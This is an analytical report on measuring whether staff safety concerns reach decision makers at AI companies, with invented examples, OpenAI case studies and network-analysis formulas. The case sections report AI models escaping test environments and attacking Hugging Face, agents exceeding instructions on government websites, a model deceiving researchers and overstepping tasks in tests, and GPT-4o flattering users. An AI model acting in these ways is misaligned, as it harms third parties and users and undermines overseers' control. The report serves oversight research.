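# Can communication analytics show whether safety concerns reach decision makers in AI companies?

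## What communication analytics is, and the path a safety concern takes

Communication analytics is the systematic analysis of an organisation's messages. An analyst may study the text or the metadata, which records who sent a message to whom and when. So far its uses have mostly been managerial. *Email Based Institutional Network Analysis* (Christidis and Gomez Losada, 2019), for example, mentions finding bottlenecks, overburdened staff and people cut off from the rest of the organisation. A newer question is whether the same methods could show a board, an auditor or a regulator that warnings about dangerous AI systems reach the people able to act on them. No published study appears to measure this inside an AI company, so the evidence comes from other kinds of organisation, such as research institutes and banks, and from a few documented episodes at AI companies.

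Here, a safety concern is a staff member's belief that a model, test, safeguard or release could cause serious harm and that someone senior should decide what to do about it. The people who train and test a model are usually the first to have one. In November 2026, for example, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* relayed an Axios report that staff at both companies feared their new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely. People outside the companies could not have formed that view independently because they did not have the models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out that most of what the public knows about developers' practices comes from what developers chose to disclose. They add that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety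 policy without breaking any law.

Boards have a milder form of the same problem. They make high-stakes decisions, and much of what they know comes from the managers they oversee. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that boards need independent and objective information, partly because insiders who see misconduct may keep quiet out of loyalty or fear of retaliation.

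Auditors will soon face this question in practice. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general), a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

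Such an auditor can most easily examine the written policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades published policies. It gives OpenAI's framework 25% for "speak-up culture" because the framework refers to a policy on raising concerns but guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. In the same framework, OpenAI promises to document reports made to its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. An outsider can therefore tell that a record should exist, but not how many concerns it contains or how many stopped before reaching decision makers.

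*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes checking whether a company complies with its framework from checking whether the framework and its implementation are adequate to the risk. Measuring the path of concerns is relevant to both. A company could follow its reporting policy fully while most concerns never get past a team lead.

### Six stages

An invented case is the simplest way to lay out the path.

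1. Noticed: an engineer finds that the software monitoring the company's AI agents misses a certain kind of sabotage, and thinks the next model shouldn't go out until someone fixes it.
2. Voiced: she tells somebody at work, perhaps only the colleague at the next desk.
3. Passed upward: she or someone she told takes it to a person with more authority. This is escalation.
4. Received: it arrives with the decision maker, the person or body with authority to stop or change the work in question.
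5. Understood: the decision maker grasps what is wrong, how bad it could be and what the engineer is asking for.
6. Answered: the decision maker records a decision and gives reasons for it.

Concerns don't always move in this order. An engineer who e-mails the chief executive directly completes the second, third and fourth stages at once, and a manager may send a concern back down for more evidence before taking it further. Some concerns also stop early for good reasons. If the team lead repairs the monitor, nobody above them needs to decide anything.

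### Who has to receive it

That last case is why "reached the decision maker" has no single meaning for a whole company, since authority sits at several levels. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out an escalation path for outside evaluators' findings that would also work for staff concerns. Findings go first to a senior employee responsible for safety. Serious or unresolved matters then go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and as a last resort to government.

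The European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) divides the executive level further. Under its model arrangement, executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks from their AI models. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they manage those risks and must not also run research or products. A committee of the board oversees both. An assessor therefore shouldn't count a concern that reaches the head of research, who has a launch date to meet, as delivered to the risk officer.

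So for each kind of decision, an assessor has to specify who must receive a concern, and by when, for it to count as having reached decision makers. The table gives invented but plausible examples.

| Decision | Decision maker | A concern counts as received if |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or repair a single test | Team lead | the team lead has it before reporting the result |
| Give a model wider access to internal systems | Safety lead | the safety lead has it before the access begins |
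| Release a model | Chief executive | the chief executive has it before approving the release |
| Change the company's safety policy | Board safety committee | the committee has it before the vote |

Whether a warning arrives in time depends on the deadline for each decision. The engineer's warning might reach the safety lead in time to keep a model away from sensitive systems, but reach the chief executive a week after the release, too late to affect that decision. A company-wide average would hide this difference and probably make the company look better, since small decisions at lower levels far outnumber releases.

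### Four rates, and fidelity

The voicing rate is the share of noticed concerns that staff raise with anyone at work. The transmission rate is the share of voiced concerns that the decision maker receives. Multiplying the two gives the reach rate, the share of noticed concerns that the decision maker receives. The response rate is the share of received concerns that the decision maker answers with a recorded decision and reasons.

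Suppose that in one year, a company's staff notice 100 safety concerns relevant to its releases. They voice 60 of them. The chief executive receives 30 and answers 12.

- Voicing rate: 60 / 100 = 60%
- Transmission rate: 30 / 60 = 50%
- Reach rate: 30 / 100 = 30%, which is also 0.6 × 0.5
- Response rate: 12 / 30 = 40%

Only 12 of the original 100 concerns got an answer. The table below shows several ways the company could raise that number, each of which changes only the voicing, transmission or response rate. The reach rate is voicing times transmission, so it rises when either of those does. The sizes of the improvements are also invented.

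| Change | Voiced | Received | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 12 |
| An anonymous channel raises voicing to 80% | 80 | 40 | 16 |
| A direct line past middle managers raises transmission to 75% | 60 | 45 | 18 |
| A duty to reply in writing raises response to 80% | 60 | 30 | 24 |
| All of these together | 80 | 60 | 48 |

If the board installs an anonymous channel here, the chief executive answers four more concerns a year. Even if the channel persuaded everyone to speak up, half of the concerns would still not reach the chief executive, who would answer 20 of the 50 that did. In practice, the rates will also affect each other to some degree. Staff who see colleagues get answers will probably speak up more, and an executive who receives twice as many concerns may answer a smaller share of them.

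The board couldn't choose a remedy from the reach rate alone. Staff at a second company might notice 100 concerns but voice only 30, all of which reach the chief executive. Its reach rate would be 30%, the same as the first company's, but a direct line past the managers wouldn't help, because they already pass on every concern they hear.

A low transmission rate does not imply that any one person is blocking concerns. If concerns have to go through three people and each passes on 80% of those they receive, about half reach the top (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), even though each person could honestly say they nearly always escalate.

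The rates also depend on what an assessor counts as one concern. If five engineers notice the same fault, that could be five concerns or one. If each engineer's warning had a 30% chance of reaching the decision maker, and those chances were independent, at least one warning would arrive 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The chances are unlikely to be independent when all five engineers report to the same team lead, so the true figure would be between 30% and 83%. For most purposes it is better to count faults, since the decision maker needs to hear of each one only once, but assessors have to state which they are counting, or two of them will get very different results from the same company.

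Filtering concerns is part of a manager's job, since a chief executive who received all of them would have no time to read the serious ones. A rate of 100% therefore isn't the goal everywhere. The rates become informative once an assessor sorts concerns by severity. Losing half of the concerns that should have delayed a release is a failure, though the same loss rate may be fine for minor ones.

An answer can also be a refusal. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees e-mailed a warning about poor monitoring, and executives told them the tests had to move quickly. If someone records a reply like that with its reasons, it counts towards the response rate, which doesn't measure whether the decision was good.

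The four rates above don't measure fidelity, which is how much of a concern's content and urgency survives until it reaches the decision maker. For example, the engineer might write, "The monitor missed four of ten planted attacks. I am confident in the result, and we should hold the release." Her manager's summary for the chief executive reads, "Monitoring has some gaps, which the team is working on." All four rates would count this as a success because the concern reached the chief executive, but the summary omits the failure figure, the engineer's confidence and her request to hold the release. One rough way to score fidelity is to list such elements in the original and count how many remain in the version the decision maker receives.

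### What each kind of evidence can reveal

Metadata is the least informative kind of evidence and the easiest to collect in bulk. Christidis and Gomez Losada used 18 months of e-mail records from a large European research institute, each showing only an anonymised sender, an anonymised receiver and a time. They mapped the 986 addresses as points and drew an arrow from one to another if the first had sent the second at least one message. Mapping ties this way, from message records or surveys, is called organizational network analysis. With such a map of an AI company, an analyst could see whether any chain of messages leads from the people who test models to the safety lead, and how many people it passes through. This gives some evidence about the third stage, passing upward, and weak evidence about the fourth, receipt. But the analyst can't tell which messages raise safety concerns, so metadata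 alone yields none of the four rates.

An analyst with access to the text of messages can find a written concern, follow it from one message to the next and compare the first version with the last. This shows whether the concern was voiced, passed upward and received, whether it stayed faithful to the original, and how it was answered, if someone wrote the answer down. Reading the text is also far more intrusive. Christidis and Gomez Losada list confining the analysis to e-mail headers as one privacy protection, and Charnock and colleagues warn that internal messaging channels such as Slack mix safety material with personal information and unrelated business strategy.

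A more basic gap is that messages never contain the concerns people notice but keep to themselves. In the invented company, an analyst who read every message perfectly would find at most the 60 voiced concerns and miss the other 40. Treating those 60 as the total, the analyst would report a reach rate of 50% when the true rate is 30%. The second company's rate would look perfect. The analyst would also miss anything staff say in a corridor or on a private messaging app (off-channel communication), which distorts the figures further.

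Formal reporting channels, such as hotlines and web forms, produce their own records, some of which the law now requires. Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, requires large frontier developers to provide a process for covered employees to anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the state's frontier AI law. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

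Those files give more direct, clearly dated evidence of whether a concern was received and answered than any other source. But a quarterly briefing can come well after a release, and a monthly status update isn't yet a decision with reasons. Only a select group of employees can use the channel, which was created by the 2025 act SB 53, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. The files also leave out concerns that employees raise with their managers in the ordinary way.

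For the first stage, an assessor has to ask people. In an anonymous survey, the assessor can ask staff whether they noticed something serious in the past year and whether they told anyone, which gives an estimate of the voicing rate. The indicators of a healthy risk culture in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* already include reporting channels that staff actively use, appropriate action on reports, and anonymous surveys on whether staff are comfortable raising concerns. Comfort is easier to ask about than silence, but it is only a proxy, because someone who has never had a serious concern may feel comfortable about raising one.

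Understanding, the fifth stage, also calls for conversation. A delivery receipt shows that a message arrived, and minutes show that an item was on the agenda, but neither shows that the chief executive knew the monitor had missed four attacks in ten. An interviewer can ask the decision maker to explain the concern in his or her own words, then compare that explanation with the original. Observers can also learn things that minutes leave out. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators who attend meetings will see how people actually make release and escalation decisions, and whether that differs from the written process.

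The intended setting is the embedded assessment, a review by outside evaluators who have employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first at Anthropic in March 2026 and a second, with Redwood Research, at OpenAI that summer. Those reviews examined how AI agents were monitored and how the agents behaved during an incident, so they provide no figures on how staff concerns move through a company. They do show that companies will let outsiders in to ask questions.

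Charnock and colleagues think employees may tell outside evaluators about concerns they never raised with management, but also that some may censor themselves or move sensitive talk to places evaluators can't observe. Both seem likely, perhaps in the same company. The voicing and reach rates both depend on the number of concerns noticed, which therefore has to come from self-report, while the number received can come from dated files and messages. An assessor would do better to give the reach rate as a range than as a single figure.

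## Where safety concerns stopped in documented cases at AI companies

Four episodes from 2025 and 2026, all at OpenAI, are public in enough detail to follow a concern through the six stages. In each, the concern seems to have reached somebody senior, and any failures came afterwards, when that person had to understand the concern or decide what to do about it. Concerns that stop with a team lead rarely become public, so these cases are not evidence that concerns at AI companies generally get through.

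### The warning about unmonitored tests

The e-mail described in the previous section warned about poor monitoring of OpenAI's newest models during testing. Two employees sent it to top executives, who wanted the tests done quickly to release the models on time. The employees say the company added no security protocols. Months later, the models broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations. This account comes from a September 2026 New York Times story. Business Standard, which also carried the story, wrote in its headline that OpenAI "ignored" the two employees.

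The employees noticed a problem, raised it directly with executives and got a reply that gave a reason, so "ignored" isn't quite the right word. A rule requiring executives to answer every warning would have changed nothing here. It is unclear whether the warning passed the fifth stage, understanding. The reported reply is about the schedule, not the monitoring, so the executives may have accepted that the monitoring was poor but judged that a delay would be worse, or they may never have looked into it. Telling these two failures apart would take an interview or the executives' own messages.

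It also matters which executives got the e-mails. According to a Chinese summary of the story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), employees told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. An assessor working from the organisation chart might have named Altman as the decision maker for test security. That assessor would probably have been wrong to count an e-mail to Altman as reaching the decision maker, and wrong to count an e-mail to Stuckey as failing to.

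According to a summary of the New York Times story, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report to it. But the company's own technical posts partly support the two employees. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on models in internal use and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. It had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The attack came from agents that were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), retrospective testing suggests that the safeguards protecting its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

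So the gap was in testing, roughly where the employees had pointed. Their e-mails came months earlier and may have concerned other tests, so nobody can be sure that doing as they asked would have stopped the attack. OpenAI has since required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That figure is a rough guide to how much the employees' request would have needed, but probably an overestimate, since the new system is probably more elaborate than what they had in mind.

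Most of the evidence in this case is in the text of one e-mail exchange. An analyst with only the metadata would see that two employees wrote to executives and got an answer, and might well take that as a sign of healthy communication. Neither the text nor the metadata would confirm that the company added no protocol. An assessor would need engineering records of which runs had monitoring and when that changed.

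### Testers who thought GPT-4o felt "slightly off"

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes both the internal warning and the decision to release the update anyway.

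Before a launch, experienced staff at OpenAI talk to each new model, a step the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the updated GPT-4o felt slightly off, and some worried about a change in its tone and style, but none explicitly raised sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. The results of its existing tests were good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against these results and decided to launch, which it now describes as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

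The warning reached the people deciding on the launch, and they weighed it, but they didn't know what it meant. No manager had watered it down. The testers felt that the model was slightly off, and the decision makers heard that some testers felt this way. The message would score close to 100% on the fidelity measure, even though it didn't mention the danger. Some people had sensed a problem with this model and others knew why sycophancy was dangerous, but the post-mortem contains no evidence that anyone connected the two before the launch. The missing communication may have been between colleagues, and an assessor who looks only at the route from staff to executives would not notice that.

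This may also not have been a safety concern. The definition requires a belief that something could cause serious harm, and a tester who finds a model's tone odd may not believe that. Assessors who apply the definition strictly would exclude one of the few cases in which a company has described its own mistake, but if they loosen it to include this case, they would also have to count every complaint about tone at every launch. It seems better to record such vague unease separately and check later how often it preceded serious problems.

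The relevant records are the testers' notes and the launch review file. Searching the company's messages for "sycophancy" would probably find the earlier discussions but miss the remarks that mattered.

OpenAI's main remedy was a promise to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good. Under the old process, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Testers' impressions did not carry comparable weight, however clearly the testers expressed them.

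### The Tumbler Ridge account

This concern was about a user and fits the definition only loosely. The safeguard in question was the company's practice on calling the police. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning". The authorities say that eight months later the account's owner, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself.

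Much of what is public about the months in between comes from lawsuits described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team read the flagged conversations, concluded that they posed a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Canadian police. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege that leaders vetoed the recommendation and deactivated the account. The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it didn't know about until after the shooting.

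The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about who said no. In complaints filed in September 2026, the plaintiffs blame the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, and allege that Altman ratified the decision. They make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which means they think it is true but don't know it at first hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says it is "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. Kwon says that they report to Kwon himself and that neither politics nor public relations plays any role in such decisions. British Columbia has since sued the company too, accusing it of failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

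The outline of the case is less disputed. Futurism reports that OpenAI has argued that its leaders, unlike its worried safety staff, didn't think the conversations pointed to an imminent threat, and that it has cited users' privacy. Altman has apologised for the failure to alert the police. So the concern did reach a decision maker, whoever that was, and OpenAI decided to close the account but not to alert the police.

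According to the complaints, the investigators called the threat "credible". OpenAI's stated policy, in a blog post from April 2026, is to notify the police when a risk is "imminent and credible". An executive could have agreed with the investigators' entire assessment and still have refused to notify the police, because a credible threat is not necessarily imminent. In that case the executive understood the concern, and the fault, if there was one, lay in the policy. Alternatively, someone may have summarised the conversations for the executive and left out whatever made them look urgent. Comparing the conversations with what the executive read would show which of these happened.

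A case file recording the flag, the investigators' assessment, who made the decision and why could quickly settle the dispute between Kwon and the plaintiffs. Without one, even metadata would help a little. If the investigators and the global affairs team exchanged no messages in June 2025, the plaintiffs' version would be less plausible. Many messages between them would show contact, but not who made the decision.

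### A delay after researchers objected

OpenAI slowed its own work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, but these slowdowns can't all be counted as successes for worried staff. The company's August statement on pacing attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman explained publicly that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outrunning safety. Staff may well have pressed for the pause, but neither explanation mentions it. On the public evidence, OpenAI slowed down because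 of the attack on Hugging Face, after the two employees' e-mails had failed to bring about a pause.

The visible trigger for a second training pause, in late September, was also an incident. The pause came within hours of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

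The better example came a few days later, on 28 September, when OpenAI said it was delaying a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had voiced (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. In internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal. Gangwar says OpenAI cancelled a launch expected in October, so the sources disagree on whether the model was delayed or cancelled.

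This concern seems to have passed through all six stages, ending in a dated decision with a public reason. It is harder to say how much the researchers' objections contributed, because the company had just paused training for the second time in three months and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The same objections might have failed in a quieter month. They also had an easier route than most, since they came from tests that the company had its own researchers run before a release. An engineer who finds a fault that nobody asked her to look for has no such route to the decision maker. The release review file would show when the researchers first objected, and whether the company was already leaning towards their position before the outside pressure built up.

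OpenAI's plan for an erotic chatbot raises a similar problem of attribution. In January the company told its wellbeing advisers that it was pressing ahead despite their concerns, and they were "unanimous—and furious", according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. OpenAI later shelved the project indefinitely, but employees and investors had also been worried, so it is unclear whose concerns led to the decision. An assessment that ended in January would have recorded that leaders overrode the concerns and missed the later decision to shelve the project.

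### What the cases have in common

| Case | Received by someone senior? | Understood? | Answer | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored tests | Yes | Unclear | Refusal, because of the schedule | E-mail text and logs of monitoring changes |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Launch | Testers' notes and launch review |
| Tumbler Ridge | Yes, but the parties dispute by whom | Unclear | Account closed, no call to the police | Investigators' case file |
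| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Apparently | Delay | Release review |

If these cases were a fair sample, the transmission rate at OpenAI would be very high. An anonymous hotline or a direct line past middle managers would have done little for these concerns, because they had already reached decision makers. Money would be better spent on improving how decision makers handle warnings, for instance by requiring executives to investigate a warning before rejecting it, or by giving the final say to someone with no launch date to meet.

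The documented cases are not a representative sample, though. A concern becomes public only if someone who knows about it talks or the company publishes it, and that is much more likely when something has gone badly wrong. A journalist can report on an e-mail to top executives more easily than on a worry that an engineer mentioned to her team lead and then dropped. The engineer has no document or story to offer, and may not even remember the worry as a warning. Concerns that executives handled well are also rarely reported, since nobody is angry about them and the company may not want to publicize a fault it has fixed.

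Warnings can become public years later for reasons that have little to do with how serious they were. Some OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The story appeared in November 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. The warnings might never have become public without that incident.

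The distortion can be surprisingly large. Across ten copies of the invented company from the previous section, staff would notice 1,000 concerns, voice 600 of them and get 300 through to the chief executives. In this example, the chief executives change a decision in response to 100 of those 300 and leave things as they are for the other 200. The chances of publicity below are guesses based on the reasoning above.

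| What happened to the concern | Concerns | Chance of becoming public | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody voiced it | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| Someone voiced it, but it never reached the chief executive | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| It reached the chief executive and changed nothing | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| It reached the chief executive and changed a decision | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 55 |

Of the 55 public cases, 45 (82%) reached the chief executive, compared with a true rate of 30%. Chief executives changed course in 5 of the 45 cases they heard about (11%), compared with a true rate of 33%. Public cases therefore greatly overstate how often these companies pass concerns upward and greatly understate how often they act on them.

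With these numbers, four public cases drawn at random would all have reached the chief executive about 45% of the time (0.82⁴), even though 70% of concerns never get that far. If every concern were equally likely to become public, this would happen less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴). The OpenAI cases are therefore compatible both with a company where most concerns stop at lower levels and with one where nearly all reach the top. Only the ratios between the chances of publicity affect the result, so halving all four chances would reduce the number of public cases without changing these percentages. The calculation also treats the cases as independent, which is a generous assumption because they come from one company within about eighteen months and may involve some of the same executives.

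Investigations that start from a disaster should be less prone to this bias than leaks are. A court or an official inquiry can question everyone who knew anything, including people who told only a colleague. If the parties in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits exchange internal documents, those may reveal concerns that stopped well below the executives. But such investigations cover only dangers that led to harm.

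The cases also don't show that OpenAI handles concerns worse than its rivals. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that models escaped their test environments too, according to 凤凰网's summary. OpenAI published the GPT-4o post-mortem itself, and a more secretive company would have kept that case from being known. Fear also affects how many cases become known, because staff may be less willing to talk since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", while the researchers said they were dismissed because the company put corporate interests before safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). General reports of alarm among staff, such as the Axios report of November 2026 about OpenAI and Anthropic, are evidence that people have noticed something, but they don't show what share of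 those worries a decision maker has heard.

A fairer sample would start from faults instead of news stories. An assessor with access to a company could list every serious fault that the company fixed or suffered from in a year, then ask who first noticed each one, whom they told and how far the warning got. The list would include warnings that led to a fix without making the news, and warnings that went no further than a team lead. It would still miss dangers that someone noticed but did not report, if they have not yet caused trouble.

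## Measuring the path from records of who writes to whom

Analysts call the people on a metadata map "nodes" and the arrows between them "ties". The tie from person $i$ to person $j$ has a weight, $w_{ij}$, equal to the number of messages $i$ sent to $j$. Direction matters because a safety concern has to travel from whoever noticed the danger to the decision maker. A chief executive who writes to all staff every week has many outgoing ties, but they don't help an engineer get a warning to the chief executive.

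### What counts as a tie

"You don't get to directly observe relationships, you get to observe communication events," Jake Hofman of Yahoo Research said in MIT Technology Review's *Can Social Networks Be Generated Automatically?* (2010). The analyst has to decide how many events make a tie, and over what period. *Inferring Relevant Social Networks from Interpersonal Communication* (De Choudhury, Mason and colleagues, 2010), which Hofman co-wrote, tests how much this decision matters. It uses two years of e-mail among 19,817 people at an American university, and the published e-mail of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. It scores each pair by the geometric mean of the messages sent each way per year, $\sqrt{w_{ij} w_{ji}}$, and keeps only pairs above a threshold.

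Raising the threshold for a tie from one message a year to five removed about nine ties in ten. De Choudhury and colleagues then used the map from each threshold to predict facts they could check, such as a person's status and who would write to whom in future. Thresholds of 5 to 10 messages each way per year gave the best predictions, which were about 30% more accurate than those from naive choices.

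An assessor looking for safety concerns shouldn't copy this rule unchanged. The geometric mean of the messages sent in each direction is zero when one side never writes, so the rule removes newsletters. But it also removes the tie between a chief executive and an engineer who sends three warnings and gets no reply, because √(3 × 0) = 0. It is better to keep one-way messages and deal with mass mail separately.

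Even a sensible threshold produces many ties the people involved would not recognise. Wuchty and Uzzi (2011), in *Human Communication Dynamics in Digital Footsteps*, compared six months of e-mail at a professional services firm with the contacts staff named in a survey. Their rule based on two-way e-mail found 83.6% of the named contacts but also linked 22.7% of the pairs who weren't contacts. Suppose an employee exchanges e-mail with 55 colleagues and would name 5 of them. The rule finds about 4 of the 5 and adds about 11 of the other 50, so nearly three-quarters of the ties it finds for her are to people she wouldn't name. She could still send a warning to one of those 11, but she may be less willing to.

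Combining all the messages in a time window can show routes that never existed. If a manager writes to the chief executive in January and hears from an engineer in March, a map of the whole quarter contains a chain from the engineer to the chief executive, even though the manager's January message could not have passed on what the engineer wrote in March. Shorter windows reduce this error but miss people who write rarely. An analyst who knows when each message was sent can avoid the error by counting only chains in which each message was sent after the one before it, and can end the window on the date of the decision, such as a release.

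The analyst also needs a rule for group mail, because one e-mail to a list of 300 people creates 300 ties, although few of them may read it. The analyst can ignore messages with more than, say, ten recipients, or count each of the 300 ties as 1/300 of a message. Chat channels are harder because a post often has no addressee. If everyone in a channel counts as connected, a single company-wide channel puts all staff one step from the chief executive. Counting only people who replied or reacted is stricter, but misses those who read the post without responding. An AI company would also have to decide whether to count messages that an AI agent sends on an employee's behalf as the employee's own.

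### Four measures

The shortest path from $i$ to $j$ is the chain with the fewest arrows leading from $i$ to $j$. A path of length one means that $i$ writes to $j$ directly. If no chain exists, $j$ is unreachable from $i$.

Betweenness measures how often a person sits on the shortest paths between other people. For person $v$ it is

$$B(v) = \sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

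where $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from $s$ to $t$ and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that go through $v$. The sum leaves out pairs with no path between them.

Reciprocity is the share of ties that run both ways. With $a_{ij} = 1$ if $i$ wrote to $j$ and 0 otherwise,

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} a_{ij} a_{ji}}{\sum_{i \neq j} a_{ij}}$$

Constraint, a measure devised by the sociologist Ronald Burt, is high when a person's contacts are few or mostly talk to one another, and low when the person links people who are otherwise separate. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of $i$'s messages, sent and received, that are with $j$. Then

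$$C_i = \sum_{j} \Big( p_{ij} + \sum_{q \neq i,j} p_{iq}\, p_{qj} \Big)^2$$

where $j$ runs over $i$'s contacts. The inner sum adds the indirect influence that $j$ has on $i$ through the contacts they share.

### A company of eight people

In a hypothetical company, Ana, Ben and Chloe test models for safety and report to a manager, Dev. Dev writes to the chief executive, Eve. Eve and the head of research, Finn, write to each other, and Finn manages two researchers, Gia and Hal. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev all write to each other, as do Finn, Gia and Hal. Ten messages passed between each linked pair last quarter, but Dev sent all ten of those between him and Eve, who never answered.

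Ana's shortest path to Eve is two steps, through Dev. Reciprocity looks healthy at 95%, because 20 of the 21 arrows belong to two-way pairs, but the safety team depends on the one unanswered arrow. An analyst who used the geometric mean would delete that arrow and conclude that the safety team had no route to Eve.

| Person | Betweenness | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben or Chloe | 0 | 0.87 |
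| Dev | 12 | 0.58 |
| Eve | 12 | 0.50 |
| Finn | 12 | 0.61 |
| Gia or Hal | 0 | 1.01 |

Dev and Finn have the same betweenness because the formula counts paths between everyone, including those from the safety team down to Gia and Hal. For this question, the analyst should count only paths that start in the safety team and end at Eve. Dev is on all three of these paths, and Finn is on none. Dev's position also matters when interpreting the testers' constraint. Ana's is high because Ben, Chloe and Dev all talk to each other, so losing contact with any one of them would affect her little, unless that person is Dev.

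Then Dev leaves. The map splits into two groups, the three testers and the other four people, and no chain leads from Ana to Eve. Reciprocity rises to 100%, because the only unanswered arrow involved Dev. A dashboard of company-wide averages would show an improvement even though the safety team had lost its route to Eve.

If Ana had also been writing to Finn, a two-step path to Eve would have survived, though Finn might hesitate to pass on a concern that could delay a launch. A map of past messages shows whom people usually write to, but someone who is worried enough may write to someone else. Ana could e-mail Eve directly, as the two OpenAI employees did when they wrote to top executives about unmonitored tests.

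### Mail and hierarchy in large organisations

Real companies are much harder to interpret than this, partly because nobody knows in advance how much upward mail is normal. The best evidence comes from Microsoft. Josephs, Peng and Crawford (2024), in *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy*, compared the company's e-mail in May 2019 with its reporting lines. They had message counts for each sender and recipient but no text. The matched and cleaned records covered about 197,000 employees, 24.6 million ties and 84.7 million messages. They divided the company into 88 teams of 99 to 19,458 people, each led by someone two steps below the chief executive.

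To track messages up, down and across the hierarchy, they defined the reporting distance between two employees as the number of steps between them on the organisation chart:

$$RD = n^{up} + n^{down}$$

Here $n^{up}$ and $n^{down}$ are the steps up and down on the shortest route from sender to recipient. The signed reporting distance, $SRD = n^{up} - n^{down}$, is the number of levels by which the recipient outranks the sender. The directed reporting distance, DRD, is the full reporting distance, RD, with a plus sign if the recipient is higher and a minus sign if lower. It is zero if they are level. If an engineer writes to her manager's manager, the route goes two steps up and none down, so all three distances are 2. If she writes to the manager of a neighbouring team under the same head, the route goes two steps up and one down, so RD is 3, SRD is 1 and DRD is +3.

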